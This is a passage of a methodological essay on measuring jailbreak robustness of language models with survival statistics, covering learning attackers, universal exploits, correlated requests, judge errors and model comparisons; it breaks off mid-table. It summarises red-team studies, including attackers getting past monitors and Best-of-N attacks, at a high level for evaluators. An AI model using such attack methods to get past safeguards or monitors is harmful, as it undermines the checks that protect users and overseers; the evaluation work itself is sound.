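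The share of successes at each step isn't enough to support that conclusion. An attacker who improves might have a hazard of 50% at the first step, 60% at the second and 70% at the third. Out of 100 requests, the attacker would succeed on 50 at the first step, 30 at the second and 14 at the third. More than half of the 94 successes still come at the first step, because fewer requests are left for the later ones.

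For Fable 5, the hazard was 247/7,826 = 3.2% at the first step and averaged 1.5% over the next two. For Fable 5.1, it was 4.7% at the first step and averaged 2.1% over the next two. The hazard fell by about half for both models, but this could have happened even if the attacker was learning, because the easiest requests had already been jailbroken and were no longer counted. The steps may also differ in size, because a growing tree can send more prompts at later steps.

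Franco's comparison of TAP with an attack that uses no feedback doesn't settle how much feedback helps. TAP succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5, while a one-shot attack that rephrases the request persuasively succeeded on 0.4%. But TAP had already reached about 3% by the end of its first step, so roughly half of its lead came before it had much feedback to use.

A fairer comparison sets the learning attacker against one that starts again. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They gave an attacker model up to ten turns to get a request past a monitor and obtain a harmful answer. After each turn, the attacker learned whether it had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. They tested 100 requests, with 20 separate runs for each.

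If M of the 20 first turns succeeded for a request, T independent repetitions of the first turn would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − M/20)^T.

If a request succeeded in four of 20 attempts, for example, at least one of ten independent repetitions would succeed 89% of the time. Kramár and colleagues added up these probabilities over all requests and compared the total with the learning attacker's results. Repetition did better at every number of turns above one.

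The comparison is made separately for each request, so differences in difficulty between requests cannot explain the result. The comparison slightly favours the learning attacker, because a request with no success in 20 first turns is treated as one that repetition can never jailbreak. The formula for independent attempts is useful here because it describes an attacker who doesn't learn.

Later turns succeeded less often than fresh starts would have, so the attacker's turns were not independent. The attacker may have kept refining an idea that had already failed. Better instructions raised the success rate of a single turn from 20% to 26%, but repetition still worked better. When Kramár and colleagues also showed the attacker three successful and three failed attacks from other runs, it did only negligibly better than repetition.

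Evidence that attackers improve is stronger when they can learn across many runs. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards prompts that work, beat an untrained model even on goals outside their training. The untrained model's successful prompts were slightly more diverse on average, so a trained attacker may do better on one attempt but gain less from further attempts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a method that rewards the attacker after every turn, so that it learns how to respond to the defender within a conversation.

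In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attackers tended to return to ideas that had worked, and those ideas tended to work again. In one version of the experiment, 13.4% of the attacks in the early rounds most resembled an earlier success, compared with the 9.3% expected from the share of earlier successes alone. From the second to the twelfth round, attacks that most resembled an earlier success had a success rate 13 to 14 percentage points higher than the others.

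Human red-teamers also apply what they learn in one test to the next, which is probably why the expert's variants did so much better than the random ones in FAR.AI's test. Overall, the evidence suggests that learning over many attacks helps a good deal, but the benefit of a few turns of feedback on one request is unproven.

Learning across requests can distort a survival curve if the tester ignores the order of the requests. An attacker who finds a good technique on request 20 will use it early on request 21, so the later requests appear easier. The tester can clear an automated attacker's memory before each request. Human attackers can't forget, so the tester can give each person the requests in a different random order and include each request's position as a predictor in the analysis.

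The system under attack may also need a reset. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *GreyZone* around working agent applications, such as an online shop and a banking assistant. They note that an attack can change stored data and so influence later runs. Before each run on the shop, for instance, they restore its data from a saved copy. Without the reset, a failed attack could leave behind a message or a changed setting that makes the next attack easier.

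### Requests that fall together

Many jailbreaks work on more than one request. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) separate a malicious prompt into an exploit, which gets around the model's safety training, and a payload, which is the harmful question. A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works with any payload. Their data come from 2023, when users of one website posted such exploits and voted for the ones that worked. The researchers believe that most jailbreaks in real use up to then were universal, partly because people can reuse and share them.

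When a jailbreak is universal, testing many requests can give little more information than testing one. Suppose an attacker tries the same ten exploits, in the same order, on each of 100 requests. Each exploit has a 10% chance of being universal and otherwise never works. There is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is universal, in which case all 100 requests are jailbroken. Otherwise, none are. The standard deviation of the success rate is therefore 48 percentage points, whereas the usual formula for 100 independent requests with the same average success rate would give 4.8.

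Most links are weaker than this. Talokar and colleagues have 176 instances, but these are 44 tasks in four wordings each, and their formulas treat all 176 as independent. If two wordings of the same task have outcomes with correlation ρ, the variance of the average over m wordings is

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where σ² is the variance of one outcome. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, shows how much the links increase the variance. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, it is 2.5, so the 176 instances carry as much information about the overall success rate as 176/2.5 = 70 independent ones.

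| Correlation between wordings | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent instances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 176 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 44 |

The paper doesn't report a correlation, so the value of 0.5 is only an illustration. At that value, the margin of error for GPT-5.1's 44% success rate would grow from about 7 percentage points to about 12.

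The same correlation can make a comparison between wordings more precise. Half of the instances tell the agent which tools to use and half do not, and each task appears in both halves. GPT-5.1 was jailbroken on 38.6% of the instances with these hints and 49.8% of those without, a difference of 11.2 points. The margin of error for this difference would be about 15 points if all the instances were independent, but about 10 with a correlation of 0.5 between all four wordings of a task, because much of the variation between tasks cancels out. Even then, the evidence that hints lower the success rate would be weak, because GPT-5.1 is one of five models and the rate was higher with hints on three of the other four.

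Even a slight correlation matters when groups are large. Franco's 7,826 requests belong to 55 subcategories, with about 142 in each. If the correlation within subcategories were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 8, and the requests would provide only as much information as fewer than 1,000 independent ones. This correction applies if Franco's success rates are meant to describe harmful requests in general, including kinds that the test left out. If they describe only these 55 subcategories, the differences between subcategories do not add sampling error.

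### Cluster bootstraps and shared frailty

The cluster bootstrap corrects the margin of error without an estimate of the correlation. For Talokar and colleagues' data, the analyst would draw 44 tasks at random from the original 44, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. The analyst keeps all four wordings of each drawn task, with their complete records, and calculates the Kaplan–Meier curve for the new set. After repeating this several thousand times, the analyst takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves as the margin of error.

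If the four jailbroken requests in the first worked example are wordings of one goal and the other four have separate goals, the eight requests form five groups. A cluster bootstrap draws five groups each time and misses the vulnerable goal in (4/5)^5 = 33% of the draws. In those draws every attempt fails, so the interval for S(10) extends to 100%. An ordinary bootstrap draws eight separate requests and misses all four vulnerable ones in only 0.4% of the draws. The cluster bootstrap correctly reflects that the red team found one weakness, but five groups are too few for a dependable interval, which usually needs a few dozen.

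Resampling the individual attempts as well can bias the results downward. Zhang and colleagues did this by drawing a new number of successes for each request, based on its observed success rate. A request with one success in 100 attempts has none in about 37% of the redraws, but a request with no successes can never gain one, so the redrawn success rates are too low. In a simulation with a true ASR@100 of 63.4%, their 95% interval contained the true value only 4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and use the lower end of the interval only as a cautious bound. Biroli's bootstrap avoids the problem by drawing whole requests.

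Shared frailty models describe the links instead of just allowing for them. Each task has an unknown factor Z, with an average of 1, that raises or lowers the hazard for all its wordings. For attempts counted in whole numbers, the model can be written as

1 − h(k) = [1 − h₀(k)]^Z,

where h₀ is the hazard for a task with Z = 1. Once Z is fixed, the wordings are independent.

For example, suppose h₀ is 10% at every attempt, and Z is 0.2 for half of the tasks (the hard ones) and 1.8 for the rest (the easy ones). The probability of a jailbreak within ten attempts is then 1 − 0.9^2 = 19% for a wording of a hard task and 1 − 0.9^18 = 85% for a wording of an easy one. If one wording of a task has been jailbroken within ten attempts, the task is probably easy, and another wording of it has a 73% chance of being jailbroken too. If the first wording has not been jailbroken, that chance is 29%. The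 difference between these two probabilities, 0.44, is the correlation between the outcomes for the two wordings.

The analyst assumes a continuous distribution for Z, often a gamma distribution, and estimates its spread from the data. A large spread means that wordings of the same task tend to succeed after similar numbers of attempts. The model can also predict results for a new task, which a cluster bootstrap can't do, but its results depend on the assumed distribution. The bootstrap is safer for estimating a margin of error around one curve.

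Neither method helps if one exploit links all the requests in the test, because the data then contain only one group. The tester needs several attackers who work on the same requests without sharing what they find. The results then vary between attackers as well as between requests, so the analyst can resample both. If the attackers do share a discovery, the tester should record when, since the hazard for every unfinished run may rise at that moment.

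### When the model changes during the test

An update during the test changes the hazard for every request still at risk. Censoring all runs at the update leaves a curve for the old version only. To use the later attempts too, the analyst can add the model version to the regression as a time-varying covariate, a predictor whose value may change from one attempt to the next. In the discrete-time model, which has one row of data per attempt, this takes one more column:

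log[h/(1 − h)] = effect of attempt number + effect of request + effect of version at that attempt.

Evaluators can separate the effect of the model version from the effect of the attempt number only if some requests reach the same attempt on different versions. Suppose the old version has an average hazard of 10% over the first five attempts and 5% over the next five, because the easy requests are jailbroken first. After attempt 5, the developer updates the model for a randomly chosen half of the requests, and their hazard over the next five attempts is 4%. The requests still on the old version have a hazard of 5% over the same attempts, so the update reduced the hazard from 5% to 4%. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole drop from 10% to 4% to the update.

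A single number for the effect of an update may also be misleading. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of one-shot persuasion rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, and that of TAP rose from 5.0% to 8.8%, but TAP's success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. An analyst would need a separate version effect for each attack and type of harm. Franco also used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, so a regression can't separate the effect of the update from that of the new attacker. Franco acknowledges that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference is due to the attacker.

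Attackers can still benefit from earlier attempts after the defending model is updated. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, attacks that resembled earlier successes kept almost all their advantage when the defending model changed. In the version that trained attacker and defender together, the advantage over rounds 13 to 24 was 11.2 percentage points just after an update and 12.0 points between updates. Resetting the attempt count at each update would therefore leave out experience the attacker still has.

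Some predictors that change over time, such as the number of refusals so far or the drift in a conversation, are harder to use than the model version because the attack itself changes them. The number of refusals may help predict the next jailbreak, but forecasting ten attempts ahead would also require predicting how many more refusals will occur. The model version raises a similar problem when a developer patches the model in response to the attacks.

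An attempt's chance of success can depend on its date even when the developer changes nothing. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their data and left it unchanged for the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as new kinds appeared. A first attempt in December was therefore more likely to get past the detector than one in March, so a tester who pools runs from different months needs each attempt's date as well as its position in the run.

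## How do errors by the judge change the time to first success?

A red-team run usually stops when the judge records the first jailbreak. If the judge mistakes a harmless response for a jailbreak (a false positive), the run ends and no later attempt can correct the error. Missing a jailbreak is a less serious error, because the attacker continues and may succeed again.

Let f be the share of harmless responses that the judge marks as jailbreaks. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in K harmless responses is

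1 − (1 − f)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge with a false-positive rate of f = 1% per attempt, which would record a jailbreak on about 40% of fully resistant requests within 50 attempts and 63% within 100. At f = 0.01%, the share reaches 63% after 10,000 attempts, the largest budget in the Best-of-N tests.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the judge detects every success but also marks a failed attempt as a success with probability f. The judge then records a success at each attempt with probability p + f(1 − p). When p and f are both small, about f/(p + f) of the recorded first successes are false. The table shows the effect of f = 1%.

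| Real success probability | Real average wait | Recorded average wait | Recorded as jailbroken within 100 attempts | False share of first successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 100% | 8% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 87% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 | 67% | 91% |
| 0 | never | 100 | 63% | 100% |

The judge's errors barely change the results for easy requests, but they make resistant requests look alike. A request with a 0.1% success probability takes ten times as many attempts on average as one with a 1% probability, but its recorded time to first success is less than twice as long.

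In Nguyen and colleagues' test of Llama 2-7B without any attack, the share of requests counted as jailbroken within 100 responses depended heavily on the judge. The language-model judge counted half of the requests, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a search for refusal phrases counted all of them. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the share at about 42%. Some responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request but no refusal.

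False positives also change the shape of the survival curve. A request stays in the test only if the response is harmless and the judge recognizes it as harmless, so

recorded S(k) = S(k) × (1 − f)^k.

This extra factor hides any group of requests that can never be jailbroken. If 46% of Phi-3's prompts are impossible to jailbreak and the judge has f = 1%, the recorded curve will still fall to about 17% after 100 attempts and almost to zero after 500. Testers could mistake this effect for the exponential decline that Halder and colleagues attribute to a minimum success probability, so they should check the judge first when they see such a decline.

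Missed jailbreaks make the first success appear to come later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the judge detects a share s of real jailbreaks, it records a success with probability sp per attempt, and the average wait grows by a factor of 1/s. A judge that misses a quarter of jailbreaks at random makes the wait a third longer. But if it never detects one kind of harmful answer, requests for that kind of answer will look impossible to jailbreak.

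### How accurate are the judges?

Topol's judge disagreed with human labels on 17.1% of 749 cases, and another 6.4% were inconclusive. Topol doesn't report how many of the disagreements were false positives. The false positive rate in the survival test must have been lower than 17.1%, because a judge that wrongly flagged that share of refusals would record a jailbreak on about 85% of resistant prompts within ten attempts. Topol's judge recorded one on only 7% of the prompts for Qwen.

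Even a much smaller error rate would matter. With f = 1%, a judge scoring ten attempts on each of 60 fully resistant prompts would record about six false jailbreaks. Topol reports six jailbreaks for Llama and four for Qwen, so judge errors could account for all ten, but not for all 31 of Phi-3's. Reading the ten Llama and Qwen responses would show whether they are real jailbreaks.

Talokar and colleagues had people check both judges in their automated attacker, STING. The task-completion judge had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94 on 260 samples, and the refusal judge had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 on 570. Precision is the share of recorded successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge records.

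High precision doesn't guarantee a low error rate in a long run of failures. Suppose half of the 260 samples were real completions. A precision of 0.99 then means about one false positive among 130 failures, which puts the false positive rate f at roughly 1%. With only one error observed, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and about 4%. If only 1% of responses were real successes, the same judge's precision would fall to about 50%. STING is partly protected because a jailbreak requires a positive verdict on every step of the plan, and because it makes at most ten attempts per request.

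Checks of flagged responses give very different results for different attacks. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), which used a majority vote of three judge models, people confirmed 94.2% of the recorded jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged. By its counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so only 22% of the recorded jailbreaks were real. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but most of its human scores are at the harmless end of the scale, which supports the counts.)

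Two equally accurate judges can produce this gap. With a false positive rate of f = 1%, precision is 94% for an attack that succeeds on 14% of attempts and 22% for one that succeeds on 0.28%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included Best-of-N attacks with up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many harmless responses to misclassify. Multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful in the paper's main example.

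The title refers to the accuracy of four other judges, which was close to 50% on a balanced set of responses that had already passed one automatic judge. That figure excludes plain refusals, which make up most of a typical run and are much easier to classify.

### Error rates in long runs of refusals

The way testers choose responses for checking can distort the error rates. Timm and colleagues validated the FAR.AI judge on 600 responses and found that it had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. They selected 400 of those responses so that the judge had flagged half of them. This method finds errors efficiently, but flagged responses are much rarer in an ordinary run.

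Suppose a judge scores 10,000 responses and flags 100, ten of them wrongly. Among the 9,900 it doesn't flag, 99 are real jailbreaks. Its false-positive rate is then 10/9,811, or 0.1%, and it misses 99 of 189 jailbreaks, or 52%. A sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses would contain about ten false positives and one missed jailbreak. The unweighted sample would give a false-positive rate of 9% and a miss rate of 1%. The tester can correct this by weighting each group by its share of all responses. If Timm and colleagues' rates are unweighted, they probably overstate false positives and understate missed jailbreaks.

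Even a representative sample may be too small. A tester who finds no errors in 300 refusals can conclude only that f is probably below 1%, which is still high enough to ruin a test of 100 attempts. The errors may also depend on the request. If a judge misreads every response to 1% of requests and makes no other errors, its average error rate is 1%, but it will record false jailbreaks on only 1% of requests, however long the test runs. The 63% figure holds only if errors are independent, so the tester needs to know both how common errors are and how they are spread across requests.

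The first recorded success is an unusual response, because the judge has picked it out of all the attempts so far. The 100 responses that Zhang and colleagues used to validate their judge included none from repeated sampling, and they write that the human check should use responses from their own tests. They also scored 310,000 responses with two judges, which agreed on 87.6%. Where real jailbreaks were frequent, the choice of judge hardly changed how many requests were jailbroken. On undefended Qwen2.5-7B, replacing a weaker judge with a stronger one lowered the success rate per attempt from 67.3% to 51.8%, but the number of requests jailbroken within 100 attempts stayed at 98. In other tests, the share of requests jailbroken differed by up to 58 percentage points between judges.

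An event that requires many successes is less sensitive to false positives and more sensitive to missed jailbreaks. With FAR.AI's 75% threshold, a false-positive rate of 2.3% could hardly produce a universal jailbreak by itself. But the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology. If it missed them at random, a variant that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average and usually fall below the threshold. The judge still recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so its misses are probably concentrated in certain variants, but the true number may be higher.

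### Does a successful prompt work again?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, open with a prompt that once produced a jailbreak but works in only five of ten repeats. Their measurements, however, concern whether the judge would give the same verdict again. When they required ten positive verdicts instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points (from 96% to 80% for PAIR). There was no drop with the judge's temperature at zero, so they attribute the drop entirely to randomness in the judge.

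Requiring ten positive verdicts in a row lowers measured success, which has been taken as evidence that a single verdict overstates it. But part of the drop could come from real jailbreaks that fail the stricter test. A judge that recognizes a jailbreak 94% of the time, independently at each reading, would recognize it ten times in a row only 54% of the time. Human labels would be needed to distinguish these missed jailbreaks from false positives. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts repeatable, but it can still make the same mistake every time.

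Hughes and colleagues tested whether Best-of-N prompts that had produced a jailbreak would do so again, sending each one another 100 times at temperature 1. On average, text prompts succeeded on 30% of the repeats, image prompts on 25% and audio prompts on 15%. The rate for text ranged from 46% on Claude Sonnet to 15% on Gemini Pro.

A failed repeat is weak evidence that the first success was false, because a prompt that works 30% of the time will fail three repeats in a row 34% of the time. To check the judge, the tester has to score the original response again. Sending the prompt again measures how reliable the jailbreak is. That matters to someone who wants to reuse or share the prompt, but not to someone who needed only one answer and already has it.

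### How harmful does a response have to be?

A judge can apply its criterion correctly and still record a response of little use to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues graded the jailbreaks they had recorded by whether the response only alluded to the harmful goal, described it in general terms or gave specific details that someone could act on. Their attack on Llama 3.1 8B, protected by SAGE, succeeded on 67 of 100 requests by the ordinary criterion but produced actionable details on only 24 (interval 13 to 28). Requiring actionable details reduced the count from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 15 to 1 on Gemma 2 9B. The counts of actionable responses are minimums, because Zhang and colleagues graded only responses that the judge had already accepted.

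They could count the stricter event because they collected all 100 responses to every request. If a run stops at the first success under the looser definition, the time to the first actionable answer is left unknown. This censoring is probably informative, because a request that has produced a vague answer may be close to producing a detailed one. Topol's runs stopped at either partial or full compliance, so they cannot give an unbiased estimate of the time to full compliance.

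With agents, a tester can sometimes define the event by what the agent does. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) requires an observable effect, so reading malicious content doesn't count as a success. It checked equal numbers of recorded successes and failures for each of two judges, which were right 94% and 98% of the time. Every error was a failure recorded as a success, so about 12% and 4% of the recorded successes were wrong.

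### Second judges, further attempts and corrections

A person can check each success the judge records and let the run continue if it was false. A test of 100 requests with 100 attempts each can produce 10,000 responses, but the person checking usually needs to read only one or a few per request. Checking removes most false positives, though it can't recover jailbreaks that the judge missed. If the run has already ended, the analyst should censor it at the rejected success, as with the misjudged runs in the Best-of-N tests.

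Accepting the first recorded recovery in ACTT-1 was less risky than accepting the first verdict of an automatic judge, because the trial lasted only about four weeks and a hospital is unlikely to record a discharge by mistake.

A second automatic judge is cheaper. If each judge has f = 1% and their errors are independent, both will misread the same response only 0.01% of the time, and the share of resistant requests recorded as jailbroken within 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%. If the second judge repeats 30% of the first one's errors, the share is still 26%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges do share errors, and that when all the other judges had misclassified a response, the remaining judge was usually wrong too.

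*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses five judge models from different companies and requires at least four to agree. An earlier panel had three judges, but one confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it saw, so its vote added almost no information. A larger panel with a stricter rule also rejects more real jailbreaks, so people should check some of its rejections.

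*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's false-positive rate is f = 1% and its errors are independent, a fully resistant request has a 63% chance of at least one flagged response in 100 attempts, but only about a 0.3% chance of five or more. Requiring several flags works poorly if the judge repeatedly misjudges responses to the same request, and it can miss requests that produce a real jailbreak only once in 100 attempts.

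The analyst can also build the judge's error rates into the likelihood. The probability of a recorded success at each attempt is

r = sp + f(1 − p).

A request with its first recorded success at attempt k contributes (1 − r)^(k−1) × r to the likelihood, and a request with no recorded success in K attempts contributes (1 − r)^K. The analyst averages these terms over the assumed distribution of p, as in the Beta model.

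*ATTCK-R* (2026) applies the same relationship to an ordinary success rate. Its judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless responses and missed 18 of 122 violations. With these error rates rounded up to 12% and 15%, the corrected rate is

(recorded rate − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15).

The paper estimates a true success rate of 68% to 73%. The correction reduces a recorded rate of 12% to zero, so it could remove every recorded success for a much more resistant model.

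Long runs make the correction even more sensitive to the false-positive rate f. Suppose 30% of requests have no recorded success after 100 attempts and the judge misses no real successes. Dividing by (1 − f)^100 puts true survival at 50% if f is 0.5%, 82% if f is 1% and 100% if f is 1.2%. Estimating an f of about 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes around 10,000 labelled harmless responses. Reading the recorded first successes is far less work, so it should usually come first. The correction can then be used to test how much the remaining errors could matter.

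## How should two models be compared, and how much testing is needed?

Even with a perfect judge, a tester who has attacked two models must still choose how to measure the difference between them. The usual measures capture different things, and which model appears more robust can depend on the measure.

| Measure | What it estimates or tests | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in ASR@k | How many more requests yield a jailbreak within k attempts | Attackers have a budget other than k |
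| Log-rank test | Whether chance could explain the gap between two curves | One model does better early and the other later |
| Hazard ratio | How much likelier the next attempt is to succeed, among requests still resisting | The ratio changes during the test |
| Restricted mean | The average number of attempts a request lasts, up to the budget | Early and late differences cancel out |

The difference in ASR@k is the easiest comparison to explain and needs no assumption about the shape of the curves. Its margin of error can be much smaller if the tester uses the same requests on both models and keeps the results for each request.

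Suppose 100 requests yield 40 jailbreaks on one model and 30 on another. If the analyst treats these as two separate samples, the difference is 10 percentage points with a margin of error of 13, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose the analyst pairs the results by request and finds that 28 requests succeed on both models, 58 on neither, 12 only on the first and 2 only on the second. Only the 14 requests with different outcomes help distinguish the models. If the models were equally robust, those 14 would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 only about 1% of the time. The margin of error for the paired difference is 7 points.

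Jailbreak studies don't always pair their comparisons. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences that screen prompts, uses chi-squared tests to compare success rates and notes that the tests are unpaired. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways of using computation on ordinary questions, pairs every comparison by question and corrects for testing several methods at once.

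### Two attacks whose curves cross

A single hazard ratio is a poor summary when the curves cross, as they did for two of Feng and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that adds machine-written text led at first, but the one that randomly alters letters had overtaken it by attempt 15. The curves for two models under the same attack can also cross.

Feng and colleagues fitted Beta distributions to these attacks (a = 0.16 and b = 0.44 for the added text, a = 0.37 and b = 2.14 for the random changes). Under these distributions, the hazard at the first attempt is 27% for the added text and 15% for the random changes, so the ratio of random changes to added text is 0.55. The hazards are almost equal at the second attempt, and the ratio approaches 2.3 after many attempts.

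A single hazard ratio averages these values, with weights that depend on how many requests are still at risk. The table shows the result for four budgets. A ratio above 1 or a lower average number of attempts means that the random changes look more effective.

| Budget | ASR, added text | ASR, random changes | Single hazard ratio | Average attempts, added text | Average attempts, random changes |
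|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 38% | 0.84 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 13 | 51% | 54% | 1.00 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 65% | 77% | 1.22 | 42 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% | 1.33 | 292 | 152 |

With a budget of 13 attempts, the better attack depends on the measure. The random changes have succeeded on more requests, the two attacks tie on the hazard ratio, and the added text is still ahead on the average number of attempts because of its early lead. A log-rank test would probably find no difference even with thousands of requests, because the early and late differences cancel. The attacks are still very different, since the added text is the better choice for an attacker with one attempt and the random changes are better for an attacker with 1,000.

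The same problem occurs in medical trials. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, discuss cancer trials in which the survival curves crossed, in one case because some groups of patients responded differently from others. They argue that an average hazard ratio cannot be interpreted in such trials, partly because it depends on the length of follow-up. *Treatment estimands in clinical trials of patients hospitalised for COVID-19* gives an example in which the hazard ratio is 0.90 even though the same share of each group has had the event by day 28.

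Royston and Parmar recommend the difference in restricted means, which is the area between the two survival curves up to a chosen time. When time is counted in attempts, this is the average number of extra attempts that one model withstands within the budget. It is meaningful whatever the shape of the curves, but it depends on the budget. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* warns that its sign can change when the curves cross. For Feng and colleagues' two attacks, the sign changes at a budget of about 22 attempts.

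The restricted-mean test is only modestly better than the log-rank test at detecting a difference between two curves. Royston and Parmar found that the two tests had about the same power when the hazard ratio was roughly constant. *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials* (2026) simulated a treatment whose benefit wanes. The restricted-mean test detected the benefit in 80% to 87% of simulated trials, depending on the cut-off, and the log-rank test detected it in 68% to 83% when follow-up stopped at the same cut-off. With all the follow-up data, the log-rank test detected it in 79% to 81%.

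For most comparisons of models, it seems best to show both full curves and report the difference in ASR at two or three budgets that the tester chose beforehand. The restricted mean is useful if a single number is needed.

### A constant ratio for every request

The hazard ratio for a whole test set can change from attempt to attempt even when the ratio for each request stays constant. The earlier test set had 50 easy requests, which succeed on 40% of attempts, and 50 hard ones, which succeed on 2%. If a newer model halves both rates, to 20% and 1%, the hazard ratio is 0.5 for every request at every attempt, but the table shows that the ratio for the whole test set changes.

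| Attempt | Hazard, older model | Hazard, newer model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 10.5% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 1.40 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.66 |

By the tenth attempt, almost all of the older model's easy requests have been jailbroken, while about seven of the newer model's 50 have not. The newer model therefore has the higher hazard from attempt 6 to attempt 14, although it is safer on every request. Someone who looked only at the hazards might conclude that the newer model's defences weaken with repeated attempts.

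The same thing happens in clinical trials. *Estimation of combined treatment effects by restricted mean survival time* points out that trialists who compare hazards can end up comparing groups of patients with different characteristics. It reports that trialists increasingly use the restricted mean instead.

The survival curves in this example do not cross, since the attacker succeeds on fewer requests to the newer model at every attempt budget. After ten attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 59% of requests to the older model and 49% to the newer one. A Cox model stratified by request, like the one Talokar and colleagues used for languages, would also avoid the problem, because it compares each request only with itself.

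### What stopping at the first success costs

Testing each request only until its first jailbreak saves attempts and does not affect the Kaplan–Meier curve, but it provides very little information about any one request.

If the first success comes at attempt T, the natural estimate of the success probability p is 1/T, which is too high on average. Its average value is

−p × ln(p) / (1 − p).

For p = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 2.303/0.9 = 0.256, more than twice the true value, because early successes give very large estimates. One request in ten succeeds at the first attempt and gets an estimate of 100%, and no late success gives an estimate low enough to balance that.

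Continuing to the second success would remove the bias. If that success comes at attempt T₂, 1/(T₂ − 1) equals p on average, provided the attempts are independent and the budget doesn't run out first.

Pooling the requests does not solve the problem either. Suppose the tester keeps trying the 50 easy and 50 hard requests on the older model until every one succeeds. The easy ones take 2.5 attempts on average and the hard ones 50. Dividing the 100 successes by the 2,625 attempts gives 3.8%, while the average success probability across requests is 21%. The pooled rate is much lower because most of the attempts are on hard requests.

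The alternative is to run every attempt in the budget, whatever happens. If a request has c successes in n attempts, and the order of the attempts is irrelevant, the tester can estimate its chance of at least one success in k attempts as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose a request succeeds on two of ten attempts, and we want its ASR@3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them include neither success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 53%. Averaging these estimates over all requests gives the ASR@3 of the test set. Zhang and colleagues calculated their success rates in this way.

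Inserting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 1 − 0.8³ = 49% instead. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. The combinatorial estimate is correct on average if the attempts are independent with a constant p, but it only works for k up to n, so Feng and colleagues needed a model to forecast 1,000 attempts from 100. The combinatorial estimate also doesn't suit attackers who learn from earlier replies, because the order of their attempts matters.

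Running every attempt does not change the estimated success rate at the full budget, because a request counts as jailbroken whether it has one success or ten. It does improve the estimates at smaller budgets. With ten attempts at each of 60 requests, the estimate of ASR@1 uses 600 results instead of 60. The extra attempts also let the tester compare requests and check whether the judge's first verdict was a fluke.

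Stopping at the first success saves fewer attempts on more robust models. For the older model in the two-group example, it reduces 1,000 attempts to about 580. But only four of Topol's 60 prompts ever succeeded on Qwen 3, so stopping early saved at most 36 of 600 attempts. Running the full budget therefore adds the fewest attempts on the most resistant models, where each success is rare and worth studying.

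### When nothing succeeds

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 60 requests, and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same success probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^600. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that p is no higher. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of trials.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that all requests share one p. Most requests may be impossible and a few easy. If an easy request is almost certain to succeed within ten attempts, the test contains only 60 useful observations, one per request. The upper limit on the share of easy requests is then 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%, about ten times as high as the limit with a shared p.

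Between these extremes, let a share θ of requests have success probability p, and the rest zero. With K requests and n attempts at each, the upper limit on θ is

[1 − 0.05^(1/K)] / [1 − (1 − p)^n].

The table gives this limit for three designs, the first two of which use 600 attempts and the third 6,000.

| Success probability of a vulnerable request | 60 requests, 10 attempts | 600 requests, 1 attempt | 60 requests, 100 attempts |
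|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
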